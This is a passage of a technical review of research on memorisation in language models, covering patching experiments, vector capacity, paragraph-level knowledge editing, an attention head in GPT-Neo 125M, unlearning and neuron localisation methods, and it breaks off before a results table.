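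*Guess or Recall?* tested whether these categories correspond to different processes inside the model. It trained small image classifiers on maps of attention weights from Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. These maps record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. The classifiers often confused recollection with the other categories. For the worst category, their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 64.7%. It rose to 89.0% with a simpler division into text that is not memorised, text the model guesses and text it recalls.

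A sequence counts as guessed if it follows a repeating or counting pattern, or if its continuation overlaps heavily with the prompt (a score of at least 0.5 on one of two standard measures). *Guess or Recall?* gives the example of a software build file that lists near-identical paths, which the older scheme classed as recollected because it had only five duplicates. The simpler scheme has three categories instead of four, which makes them easier to tell apart, but it kept a clear lead after a correction for chance.

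For recalled text, the most distinctive attention was in the last layers and went to the few tokens just before the one being predicted. *Guess or Recall?* takes this as evidence that the model fills gaps between stored tokens. The same pattern would also appear if the model had memorised a chain in which each token leads to the next. The classifiers also used only attention weights, although Pythia 160M could still memorise 40 tokens on average with its attention frozen.

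The most direct way to separate recall from prediction is to remove a text from the training data and train again. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) did this with filters of different strengths. Even with a filter based on runs of five tokens, models could complete a numbered list of chapters, a calendar and the opening of a list of American presidents with their terms of office.

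Retraining is expensive, so Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs only the finished model. For a prompt p and continuation s, they require both

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

where m and n are chosen thresholds. They estimate P(s) by averaging the probability of s after many prompts drawn at random from the training data. If "John Doe" is likely after "The murder was committed by" but also fairly likely after other prompts, the ratio is low and the test does not count the pair as memorised.

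For the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55–90% of the sequences that count as memorised under the usual criterion failed this one. About 40% failed even in a set of sequences that occurred only once in the training data. On the 50 passages for which retraining a small model was feasible, the ratio correlated with the effect of removing the passage from the training data (r = 0.71).

These percentages do not measure how much text a model could produce without having been trained on it. The test could fail to count a slogan printed under thousands of articles as memorised because the slogan is common, although a model could learn it only from training. Conversely, the test may count "Part 2, Part 3, Part 4" as memorised because it is unlikely after a random prompt but easy to predict after "Part 1".

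### Information held in more than one place

The main weakness of the prompt experiment is that it replaces one state at a time. Suppose either "Dursley" or "Privet Drive" in a prompt is enough to make the model predict "thank". Replacing the state at one name leaves the other intact, so the model still predicts "thank" after every patch. The token's dependency score is 0, even though the model would stop predicting it if the states at both names were replaced. The heron example had the same problem when either of two components was enough.

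The altered prompts give some reason to suspect this kind of redundancy. Every altered prompt that still triggered the line contained "Dursley" or "Privet Drive", and several contained only one of them. Álvarez Lucendo similarly found that inserting identifying tokens into natural text or changing its prompts had no detectable effect on memorisation. He attributes this to the many redundant cues in ordinary language, and cites earlier work in which models could often recall a token from a small part of its context.

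Redundancy could also explain why later tokens in the continuation depend less on the prompt. Each correct token the model generates is another clue to which passage it is reciting. By the time it reaches "thank", the text contains "Privet Drive" whether or not the original prompt did. Later tokens would then depend less on any one prompt state even if the model produced every word from memory.

Huang and colleagues conclude that no representation of the prompt encodes the entire memorised sequence. Their experiment supports this for single states, but several states together could still hold much more of the passage than any one of them. A stronger test would replace the whole prompt with random text of the same length, keep the tokens generated so far, and compare the treatment model with the control model. The control model would receive the original prompt as well as the generated tokens.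 Each memorised token would then fall into one of four groups:

| | Control model also predicts it | Only the treatment model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives without the prompt** | Ordinary prediction from nearby words | Memorised link to the words just generated |
| **Lost without the prompt** | Ordinary prediction that uses the prompt | Recall that depends on the prompt |

If Huang and colleagues are right, most tokens that the treatment model still predicts without the prompt will be ones the control model also predicts. If many are predicted only by the treatment model, the passage is stored at least partly as a chain, and an edit to the prompt's states would leave the later links in place. Shuffled passages would give the clearest answer, because ordinary language prediction is almost no help with them.

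## How many tokens one internal vector can carry

When Huang and colleagues patched the treatment model's states into the control model, they recovered one or two tokens of a memorised passage and almost never four. An internal vector may be too small to hold more tokens. If so, the result would reflect a general limit of transformers, and we could learn little about memorisation from it.

The arithmetic does not support this explanation. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give an upper bound on the number of tokens L that one vector can specify:

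L ≤ d × b / log₂|V|

where d is the number of entries in the vector, b the number of bits per entry and |V| the size of the vocabulary. A vector of 2,048 entries at 16 bits each contains 32,768 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so the vector could specify up to 1,931 tokens. For Pythia 160M, whose vectors have 768 entries and whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, the same formula gives about 790. This is only a count of how many texts the vector could tell apart. A model also has to be able to turn the vector into text.

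### Vectors optimised to produce a chosen text

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, had already found that a small model can do this. They used a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers and 117 million parameters, close in size to Pythia 160M. For each target sentence they started from a random vector z, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted z by gradient descent to maximise

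Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1), z)

which is the log-probability of the sentence's tokens, each given the tokens before it. They then gave the model nothing but a start marker and z, and let it generate freely with greedy decoding.

They tried this on 256 sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. The sentences had up to 128 words, but most had 40 or fewer. The score is BLEU, which measures the overlap in runs of up to four words and reaches 100 for identical texts.

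| Where z enters | Positions that receive z | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings (the model's input vectors) | All | 33.99 |
| Layer 6, after attention | First only | 99.80 |
| Layer 6, after attention | All | 100.0 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP | First only | 99.25 |
| Just before the output probabilities | All | 6.72 |

The rows marked "first only" are the closest to the patching experiment. In these rows, z enters only at the start marker, not at the generated tokens. It still affects those tokens because later attention heads can read the altered state, just as they can read a prompt state patched in a middle layer.

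The failure in the last row fits the earlier results on last-layer patches. A vector added just before the output changes each token's score by an amount that stays the same at every step. It can therefore make some words more likely throughout, but it can't make the model produce them in a particular order.

Kuratov and colleagues put the vector somewhere else. They placed it in front of the text, as an extra input with a position of its own, and again optimised it for one text at a time while the model stayed frozen. Such a vector passes through every layer, and all later positions can attend to it, so it stays present for every generated token. They looked for the longest text of which the model got at least 99% of the tokens right:

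| Model | Book text | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 80 tokens | 65 tokens |
| Pythia 1.4B | 160 tokens | 139 tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens |

The models did not need to have seen the text before. Fan fiction published after October 2024 gave nearly the same results as old books that were in Pythia's training data.

Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 32 vectors, Pythia 160M reproduced 2,016 tokens, which nearly fills its context window. Huang and colleagues patched the same model, replacing one vector for every prompt token, so limited capacity cannot explain why the patch failed at four tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because their vectors entered at a chosen layer rather than at the input, but the steering results show that a middle layer works too.

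The two results seem to conflict on whether a vector can carry text at the input. Subramani and colleagues suspected that their vector failed at the embeddings because this layer captures only low-level information. That explanation looks doubtful, because Kuratov and colleagues encoded a long text in an input vector. A more likely cause is that Subramani and colleagues added the same vector to every token's embedding, which makes the tokens harder to recognise, whereas Kuratov and colleagues left the token embeddings unchanged.

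Bits are a better unit for this capacity than tokens. Kuratov and colleagues also measured cross-entropy, which is how unpredictable a text is to the model, in total bits. For a given model, the vector reduced this total by a roughly constant amount, about 396 bits for Pythia 160M on book text. The model could perfectly reproduce any text whose total was lower than that. Over 80 tokens, 396 bits is about 5 bits per token, so four typical tokens would use only a twentieth of the capacity.

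### Exact text without usable content

A vector that meets the 99% threshold can still fail to reproduce its text when the model generates freely. Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy while supplying the correct preceding tokens, so one mistake could not cause another. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the models generate without this correction. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 1,568-token texts fell from 99.96% to an average of 40%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, which suggests that most texts came out either almost complete or almost entirely wrong. In a related test, vectors with about 99% accuracy nearly always failed on the first or second token, and free generation then recovered less than 1% of the text.

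Recovery tests can underestimate what a vector contains. A vector can specify more than a thousand tokens correctly and still appear to contain nothing because the model gets the opening wrong.

Tarasov and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the text one token at a time. They optimised the vector until the model produced the first token, then repeatedly added the next token to the target and continued from the current vector. They stopped when they could no longer get an exact match within a fixed budget. This gave exact recitations of 1,438 tokens on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 430 for Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia figure is more than twice the 160 tokens that Kuratov and colleagues reported for the same model, so these numbers depend on how hard the experimenter searches and are best read as lower bounds.

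The model does not seem able to use the vectors as summaries. When Tarasov and colleagues put one in front of the original text and asked multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell somewhat, and when the model had to write out its answers, it failed almost completely. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored the model's abilities. Equally good vectors for the same text could be nearly orthogonal. Tarasov and colleagues call the effect "brittle steering", in which the vector pushes the model through one particular sequence of tokens. There is little reason to expect a model to produce such a vector when it reads an ordinary prompt.

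### How far ahead ordinary states reach

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied what ordinary states actually contain in *Future Lens*, using GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer open model. They tried to predict up to four tokens of the model's own continuation from single states taken from ordinary text. They used only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly.

The simplest method was a linear probe, a matrix trained to predict a later token directly from the state. For the second token ahead, the probes were right about 25% of the time at layer 14, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only the preceding word. For the fourth token, the best probe was right about 16% of the time.

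Their strongest method was a form of patching. They inserted the state once, at the last position of an unrelated prompt, where later positions could access it through attention. They also trained that prompt, as a series of ten vectors, to bring out the state's information about the next tokens. The method's accuracy was just over 48% for the second token and 47% for the fourth, so it seems to fall very little with distance.

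The comparison across distances is misleading, however, because Pal and colleagues supplied the true tokens in between. Suppose the original text is "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New York City". To test the third token, they patched in the state from "in" and added "New York" to the text, which makes "City" easy to predict from the words alone. The linear probes don't use these added tokens, so their decline better measures the effect of distance, although they miss any information that a single matrix cannot extract. Neither method measures how often one state yields four correct tokens in a row.

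The figures may be higher for memorised text, because a model is usually confident while reciting. The trained prompt's accuracy on the second token rose from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. In one example, the state at "from" in "Marty McFly from" decoded at layer 25 to the whole film title, "Back to the Future". But accuracy on names in general was no better than on other text, at 44%, 42% and 37% for the second, third and fourth tokens. Confident predictions are also often ones that the supplied words make easy.

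Later work suggests that how far ahead an internal state carries information depends on the task. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed states for information about tokens up to eight positions ahead while models wrote out their reasoning. Accuracy generally fell with distance, especially on questions about factual knowledge, and fell less on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern.

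*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much the computation on a prompt has in common with the model's final state at each later token. This overlap fell quickly when the model generated text from a formal grammar. It stayed high when the model had to find a path through a network, and the prompt's states contained more information about the second stop on the route than about the first. That makes sense, since a model cannot choose the right first step without some information about where the path leads. A model reciting a paragraph doesn't need to look ahead like this, because it can work out each word when it gets there.

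*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites a study that found little information about later tokens in the states of small models and a modest amount in larger ones. Huang and colleagues studied Pythia 160M, a small model, so a state in a larger model might carry more of a memorised passage than they found.

### Teaching a model to compute the vector itself

Writing a long text into a model's weights is harder than adding a steering vector from outside, because the edited model must compute a suitable state by itself whenever it reads the prompt. ROME edits the weights to store short facts, and its successor MEMIT stores many facts at once by changing MLP matrices in several layers.

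Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything is Editable*, extended the approach to whole paragraphs with a method called UnKE. It has two stages:

1. At layer 7, take the state at the last token of a question and optimise a change to it until the model produces the desired answer.
2. Retrain the weights of layer 7 so that the layer outputs this new state by itself, while keeping its outputs the same at the other tokens of the question and on a sample of ordinary text.

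The test of UnKE and MEMIT used Llama 2 7B and 1,000 questions whose answers were invented paragraphs. UnKE scored 98.7 out of 100 and MEMIT scored 41.0 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. UnKE changes the target state at only one position, so an edited model can use the question alone to compute a single state that makes it generate an entire paragraph.

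Deng and colleagues' results only partly support their argument that long texts need more than an MLP because models store knowledge across many parts. When they retrained only the MLP of layer 7, the score was still 93.2, and when they retrained only the attention weights, it was 90.2. Both scores are far above MEMIT's. Protecting the other positions made more difference, as the score fell to 46.5 without that constraint.

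Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, came to a different conclusion about positions. They hold that changing a single token's state cannot reliably produce a long text, a limit they call the "efficacy barrier". In their tests, MEMIT and a related editor, AlphaEdit, became much worse once the target exceeded 30 tokens. AnyEdit therefore divides the work:

1. Split the target text into chunks, typically of 40 tokens.
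2. Choose the layers to edit by causal tracing, and one position for each chunk.
3. Give the model the question and all earlier chunks, and optimise the state at the chosen position until the model produces the next chunk.
4. Change the weights so that the model computes all these states itself.

*ManiEdit* makes clear that the position has to be the last token before the chunk, because a state at the end of the chunk comes too late to affect it. In a 120-token answer, the last token of the question would drive tokens 1 to 40, token 40 would drive tokens 41 to 80, and token 80 would drive tokens 81 to 120.

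Jiang and colleagues justify this with the chain rule of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For a question X, an answer split into chunks Y_1 to Y_K, and edited states h_1 to h_K, the rule gives

I(X; Y | h_1 … h_K) = Σ I(X; Y_k | Y_1 … Y_(k−1), h_1 … h_K)

They then simplify each term with two assumptions. Later states cannot affect earlier chunks, and once a chunk is known, the states inside it add no information. What remains for each chunk is

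I(X, Y_1 … Y_(k−1); Y_k | h_k)

which involves only one edited state, so an editor can deal with the chunks one after another.

The chain rule holds for any way of splitting any text, including no split at all, so it cannot show that one position is too few. The assumption about known chunks is also questionable. An unedited model computes its states from the text, so they add no information to it. But an optimised state includes a change that the text does not determine, and that change can specify what comes next. The steering experiments depend on this. The formal statement of the efficacy barrier doesn't show that one position is too few either, because it only defines how to score an edit and has no term for length. The case for editing several positions therefore depends on the experiments.

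| Method, on Llama 3 8B | States it optimises | Weights it changes | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | None | 23.7 |
| MEMIT | One | MLP matrices | 30.5 |
| AnyEdit | One per chunk | MLP matrices | 93.0 |
| UnKE | One | A whole layer | 93.3 |
| AnyEdit* | One per chunk | A whole layer | 99.7 |

Working in chunks helps enormously when the editor changes only MLP matrices. When the editor retrains a whole layer, editing at a single position already does as well as AnyEdit, and chunks add about six points. MEMIT's poor score therefore reflects how it changes the weights, or which token it edits, more than how many tokens one state can drive. Even in AnyEdit, each state drives about 40 tokens, ten times the number that the patching experiment failed to recover.

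Jiang and colleagues suggest that the influence of an edited state fades with distance. This may be true of their edits, which use only 25 optimisation steps and cap the size of the change. Subramani and colleagues found no such limit with a smaller model, even though they inserted their vector only once.

Plain fine-tuning, which continues training on the new text, may not require choosing a position. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, attribute its earlier failures to how researchers set it up. With a better set-up, it outperformed the specialised editors at writing many texts at once, and its average lead grew from 6.8% to 10.8% as the batches got larger.

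Two successors to AnyEdit still split text into chunks but no longer treat all tokens alike. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) places the chunk boundaries where the text departs most from what the model expects. *DynEdit* (2026) reports that the tokens the model is most uncertain about are the hardest to edit, and covers them with more editing windows. Both methods fit the finding that how much of a vector's capacity a text uses depends more on how surprising the text is than on how long it is.

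### What a vector can hold and what it does hold

An experimenter can optimise one steering vector to make a frozen model produce a long text, but this doesn't show that the states a model computes from an ordinary prompt contain a memorised passage. The steering vector has to specify everything that the frozen model would not predict by itself. A model trained on the passage can also use its changed weights and the words it has just produced at each new position. The whole passage therefore doesn't have to be in the states of the prompt, which may hold only the next few tokens.

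The steering results strengthen the patching experiment in one respect. It was unclear whether any patched state could guide the control model's output for long, but a suitable input vector can guide Pythia 160M through 80 tokens of unfamiliar text. The treatment model's states evidently were not suitable, though they could still contain more of the passage in a form that only the treatment model's own weights can use.

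A trained prompt like the one in *Future Lens* could test this. The experimenter would train the prompt on some of the memorised passages so that the control model decodes the treatment model's states, then test it on the other passages without supplying the tokens in between. If it recovered 20 or 30 tokens, the states would hold far more than simple patching revealed. The test would be better run on more than one model, because UnKE retrained a single layer and got one state to make the model generate a paragraph, and ordinary training might occasionally produce something similar.

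## An attention head that follows rare words in GPT-Neo 125M

The strongest early evidence for partial localisation comes from GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found one head that seemed especially involved in recitation. They could also make the model unlearn memorised paragraphs by changing only a thousandth of its weights.

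The researchers used text from the Pile, the model's public training dataset. They left out paragraphs containing words that were unusually common in their sample, such as "copyright" and "license", and paragraphs in which fewer than half of the tokens were distinct. This left 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens each. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each paragraph and counted how many of the next tokens it got right before its first mistake.

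| Correct tokens before the first mistake | Paragraphs | Use in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 442 | Memorised |
| 11–49 | 586 | Left out |
| 0–10 | 12,422 | Not memorised |

The memorised examples printed in the paper are all boilerplate, such as newsletter sign-up forms, a baseball trademark notice and code for web pages. One paragraph in the full set occurs 40,382 times in the Pile. The results may not apply to passages from books, which usually have far fewer copies.

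### Changing one word of the prompt

Stoehr and colleagues replaced each prompt token in turn with a random one and had the model generate the next 50 tokens again. When they replaced the word "email" in a newsletter sign-up text, about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, the model got only the first five tokens right instead of all 50. On average, tokens near the end of the prompt mattered most, but for some paragraphs a few distinctive words near the beginning had a similar effect.

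Because the count stops at the first mistake, it can exaggerate the damage. One memorised prompt ends with "Sign up for Take Action Now and get", which the model continues with "three actions in your inbox every week". With one token of the prompt changed, it produced "03 in your inbox every week", then returned to the memorised text, including the thanks for signing up and the offer of a $2 subscription. That continuation scores 0 out of 50, although most of the passage survived. In other examples the model did produce different text, which was usually grammatical and on the same subject.

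Even if changing "email" made the recitation break down completely, that would not show that the passage is stored at that word. As in any disruption test, the word may be necessary for the recitation even though no single state or component could produce the text.

Paragraphs that the model had not memorised were easier to disrupt, as measured by how far its output departed from the original continuation. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that memorised text is more "baked" into the model. A simpler description is that the model gives its top-ranked next word a higher probability when it recites, so a small disturbance is less likely to change which word ranks first.

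### Which weights the prediction is sensitive to

To look for the weights involved, Stoehr and colleagues used gradients. The gradient for a weight measures how quickly the model's prediction error on a text would change if that weight changed slightly. They computed the error E on the 50 tokens of the continuation and gave each weight matrix the score

score = max |∂E / ∂w|

where the maximum is over all weights w in the matrix. Each layer has 50 matrices, four for each of the 12 heads and two for the MLP, so the whole model has 600 scores. They averaged each score over 50 memorised paragraphs and, separately, over 50 others.

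The paper describes this result inconsistently. According to the abstract, gradients in the lower layers are larger for memorised paragraphs, but according to a figure caption they are smaller. An appendix suggests how to reconcile the two. Memorised paragraphs have smaller gradients overall, because the model already predicts them well, but a larger share of their gradient is in the lower layers. The pattern shifts gradually from paragraphs the model reproduces very little of to those it reproduces in full.

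The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out most. Both numbers count from 0, so this is the third head in the second layer. A head's query and key matrices determine which positions it reads from, and its value matrix determines what it takes from them. The result is striking because each MLP matrix has 48 times as many weights, and therefore many more chances to contain a large gradient.

But a large gradient shows only that the prediction is sensitive to a weight. The weight could affect the prediction of many passages without storing any of them.

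### Finding a passage without storing it

To find out what head 2 attends to, Stoehr and colleagues then ranked the tokens in each paragraph's prompt from the rarest to the most common in their corpus. They measured how much attention each head in layer 1 gave to each rank when the model processed the first generated token, and added up the results over all paragraphs. For head 2, attention and frequency rank had a correlation of −0.97. In the newsletter text, it attended to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attended more to punctuation and common words.

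This correlation is based on totals over thousands of paragraphs, so attention in a single paragraph may follow frequency much less closely. Ties also affect the correlation, because repeated tokens share a rank, which leaves the highest ranks empty in many paragraphs and lowers the totals for common words in every head. The contrast with the other heads is therefore more informative than the correlation alone.

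The measurement also covered the whole corpus, where only about 3% of paragraphs were memorised, so head 2 evidently follows rare words in ordinary text too. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found similar heads in translation models. In each of their four models, one head in the first layer was much more important than the others in that layer, and it tended to attend to the rarest words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it attended most to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word. Singling out rare words is useful in translation for reasons unrelated to reciting training data.

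Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the stored text. The head would then help find the passage, while other parts of the network could store it. Huang and colleagues' experiment with frozen attention makes this plausible, since changes to the MLPs alone could store most of a passage.

However, the query and key matrices determine the attention pattern, whereas the largest gradient was in the value matrix. The head could attend to rare words in any text and still have learned to extract information from them that matters for a few memorised passages. In that case, it would store a little of what the model needs to reproduce those passages.

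In an appendix, Stoehr and colleagues patched activations between a run on the original prompt and a run on a prompt with one token changed, at the position of that token. They patched in both directions, to test both recovery and disruption, and the results pointed to components other than head 2. They did not switch head 2 off, which would have been the most direct disruption test.

The experiment measured only the first generated token that the changed word had affected, so it doesn't show whether any patch restored the rest of the passage. Even a full recovery could be trivial, because the two prompts differ in only one token. Patching that token's input vector restores the original prompt, and the model will then reproduce the whole paragraph.

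### Unlearning with a thousandth of the weights

The most practical result came from changing the weights. Stoehr and colleagues trained the model to minimise a contrastive objective:

L(θ) = −NLL(memorised; θ) + KL(θ, θ₀; not memorised)

θ denotes the current weights and θ₀ the original weights. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is low when the model gives the continuation a high probability, so the minus sign makes training lower that probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on the other paragraphs have moved from the original model's, and it keeps the edit from damaging those predictions.

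They compared three versions of this training, each with 10 steps:

| Weights allowed to change | Result |
|---|---|
| All | The model unlearned memorised paragraphs, with some damage to the others |
| The 0.1% with the largest gradients | More unlearning and less damage |
| A random 0.1% | Failed |

In this model, 0.1% of the weights is about 85,000. These can lie anywhere in the network, so the experiment does not isolate head 2. Stoehr and colleagues tested the edited model only on the original prompts, so it may still recite the memorised text when a prompt is altered.

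The weights are selected before the first step, when θ equals θ₀ and the KL term is at its minimum of zero. The gradient of that term is therefore also zero, so if the experiment followed the formula, the memorised paragraphs alone determined which weights had the largest gradients. Stoehr and colleagues kept that selection for all 10 steps. From the second step on, the other paragraphs limited the damage, but they did not help to pick out weights specific to memorised text. This also explains why head 2's value matrix came first with both the plain error and the contrastive objective, since the two measurements are nearly the same.

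The comparison with random weights is weaker than it seems for a related reason. Adam, the optimiser they used, initially moves each selected weight by about the same amount η. For a small step, the objective therefore changes by roughly

ΔL ≈ −η Σ |g|

where the sum runs over the gradients g of the selected weights. For a fixed number of weights, the largest gradients give the largest possible sum. A random selection is bound to be slower at first, wherever the passage is stored. After more steps, or with more weights, it might have worked.

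In a second experiment, Stoehr and colleagues tried to replace each memorised continuation with the one the model had produced from a changed prompt. They lowered the NLL of the new continuation and kept the KL term. Changing the selected 0.1% of weights worked about as well as changing all of them, but replacing a passage was harder than unlearning it. This is to be expected, since breaking an exact recitation is easier than producing one. What the model learned from many copies of the original paragraph may also interfere with the new continuation.

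### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Stoehr and colleagues present the fine-tuning as evidence that their localisation is useful for editing. They were responding to Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, who had found almost no connection between the two. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how much causal tracing restored the right answer, and how well ROME could write in a false one by editing that layer's MLP. They scored an edit as

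(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability all the way to 1.

If editing worked best where the model stores a fact, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. Knowing which layer was edited explained nearly all the variation in success:

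| Used to predict the edit's success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The researchers suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream.

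The two studies are compatible because they localise different things. Causal tracing finds where information passes through the network in one run. A gradient measures the effect of a small edit to a weight, so gradients unsurprisingly predict which edits work quickly. Hase and colleagues also edited short facts in MLP layers, not paragraphs.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, chose where the models would store the information to be unlearned. They fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on questions about invented authors. For the authors to be forgotten later, they let training change only a random 10% of the MLPs' value vectors (the patterns that neurons add to the residual stream). They then made the models unlearn those authors by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. With four unlearning methods, they found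 no significant difference between the two choices in the balance between forgetting and retention.

Differences between the experiments may explain why random weights failed in GPT-Neo but not here. Lee and colleagues changed a much larger share of the weights and compared the methods over the whole course of unlearning, whereas Stoehr and colleagues stopped after 10 steps. A large enough random set of weights can apparently suppress what another set stores, given enough steps.

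The same problem arises with attention heads. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, trained edits that made the model Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully. Edits at 16 random heads were often as good as edits at 16 heads that a standard method had linked to truthfulness. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five were as effective as fine-tuning that was not restricted to particular heads. If changing head 2 alone had stopped GPT-Neo from reciting memorised text, that would have been weak evidence that the head stored the text until someone had tried equally well-trained edits on other heads.

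Location may still affect how long the removal lasts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in known, randomly chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the details to varying degrees but barely distinguished the right weights from the others. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the best scored 0.515 for precision on email addresses, where 0.5 is chance. A simple method restricted to the right weights erased the addresses well, and fewer of them came back after further training. But the best existing method was just as good at keeping phone numbers and driver's licences from coming back. The experiment shows that knowing the location can help when a passage has one, but not whether ordinary training stores memorised text in so small a part of the network.

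### Attention in larger models

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, tested attention in six larger GPT-Neo and Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. They bypassed the attention in one layer at a time by making every position attend only to itself. Bypassing an early layer's attention stopped recitation, but it also made the models incoherent and no better than chance on several benchmarks. In the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers, the same change greatly reduced recitation and had little effect on the benchmarks. Recitation fell less in larger models.

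Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the later layers is mainly responsible for memorisation. Their result leaves open a role for an early head, because bypassing all the heads in an early layer does too much damage to reveal what one of them contributes. The later layers may also only turn information from earlier layers into the next word, rather than store the text, and most benchmarks tolerate small errors that would spoil an exact match. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) similarly proposes that early layers establish what an exact recitation needs and later layers convert it into output probabilities. That would fit both the gradients in GPT-Neo 125M and the results of Menta and colleagues, but it is still a hypothesis.

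Eichin and colleagues stopped recitation by disabling a single head, which they chose for its influence on the output rather than its attention to rare words. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) suppressed much of the recitation in three models by removing either of two different sets of heads, so those models are unlikely to rely on one head for all their memorised text.

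## Neurons and small circuits tied to memorised text

Neurons are much smaller than attention heads and far more numerous. Pythia 6.9B has about half a million of them in its MLP layers, so recalling a passage could in principle depend on a few neurons that no other passage uses. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) tested whether five methods could find such neurons.

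Chang and colleagues judged a choice of neurons by setting their activity to zero, which removes their value vectors from the MLP's output. They preferred this to rewriting weights because, as Hase and colleagues had found, a flexible editor can succeed in the wrong place. Each method gives every neuron a score for one passage:

| Method | What the score measures | Time per passage, Pythia 6.9B |
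|---|---|---|
| Zero-Out | Rise in prediction error when only that neuron is off | 8.5 hours |
| Integrated gradients | Effect on the passage's probability as the neuron's activity grows from zero to its normal value | 43 minutes |
| Activations | The neuron's average activity times the length of its value vector | 0.3 seconds |
| Slimming | A trained mask between 0 and 1 that scales the neuron's activity | 12 seconds |
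| Hard Concrete | A similar mask, pushed towards exactly 0 or 1 | 1 minute |

The last two come from pruning, the study of how to shrink a network. Slimming trains the masks m of all neurons together to minimise

prediction error on the passage + λ Σ |m|

where λ sets the price of keeping neurons on. A neuron keeps a high mask only if the model needs it to predict the passage.

### Planting a sentence in known neurons

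Nobody knows which neurons a model uses for a passage from its training data, so Chang and colleagues created cases in which they knew the answer. They took 156 sentences that the models had never seen, each defining something that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and trained only the value vectors of a random 0.1% or 1% of its neurons until the copy had memorised the sentence. They then measured recall, the share of these neurons that a localisation method found.

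With 0.1% of the value vectors trained, recall in per cent was:

| Method | GPT-2 124M, choosing 0.1% | Pythia 6.9B, choosing 0.1% | Pythia 6.9B, choosing 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 46.4 | 82.3 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |
| Zero-Out | 54.1 | Not run | Not run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 29.3 | 39.6 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 34.0 | 59.5 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

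Every method did far better than chance, but recall does not penalise wrong choices. When a method chooses as many neurons as the experimenters planted, recall equals the share of its choices that are right, so about half the neurons that even the best methods chose on Pythia 6.9B were wrong. Hard Concrete reached 82.3% recall by choosing five times as many neurons as were planted, and only about one in six of its choices was right.

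Some of these errors may not be due to the methods. Chang and colleagues point out that the model may not have used every neuron they allowed it to train. Recall was higher when they trained fewer neurons, which fits that explanation.

Success here does not show that ordinary training confines a passage to a few neurons, and neither does success with the personal details that Boglioni and colleagues planted.

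### Switching neurons off

The second benchmark uses text that the models memorised during their original training, with 505 passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. For each passage, Chang and colleagues switched off the 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores in every layer except the lowest, where switching off neurons damaged recall of all the passages. They then measured how many tokens of the continuation the model still predicted correctly, for that passage and for the others. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, with 0.5% of neurons off.

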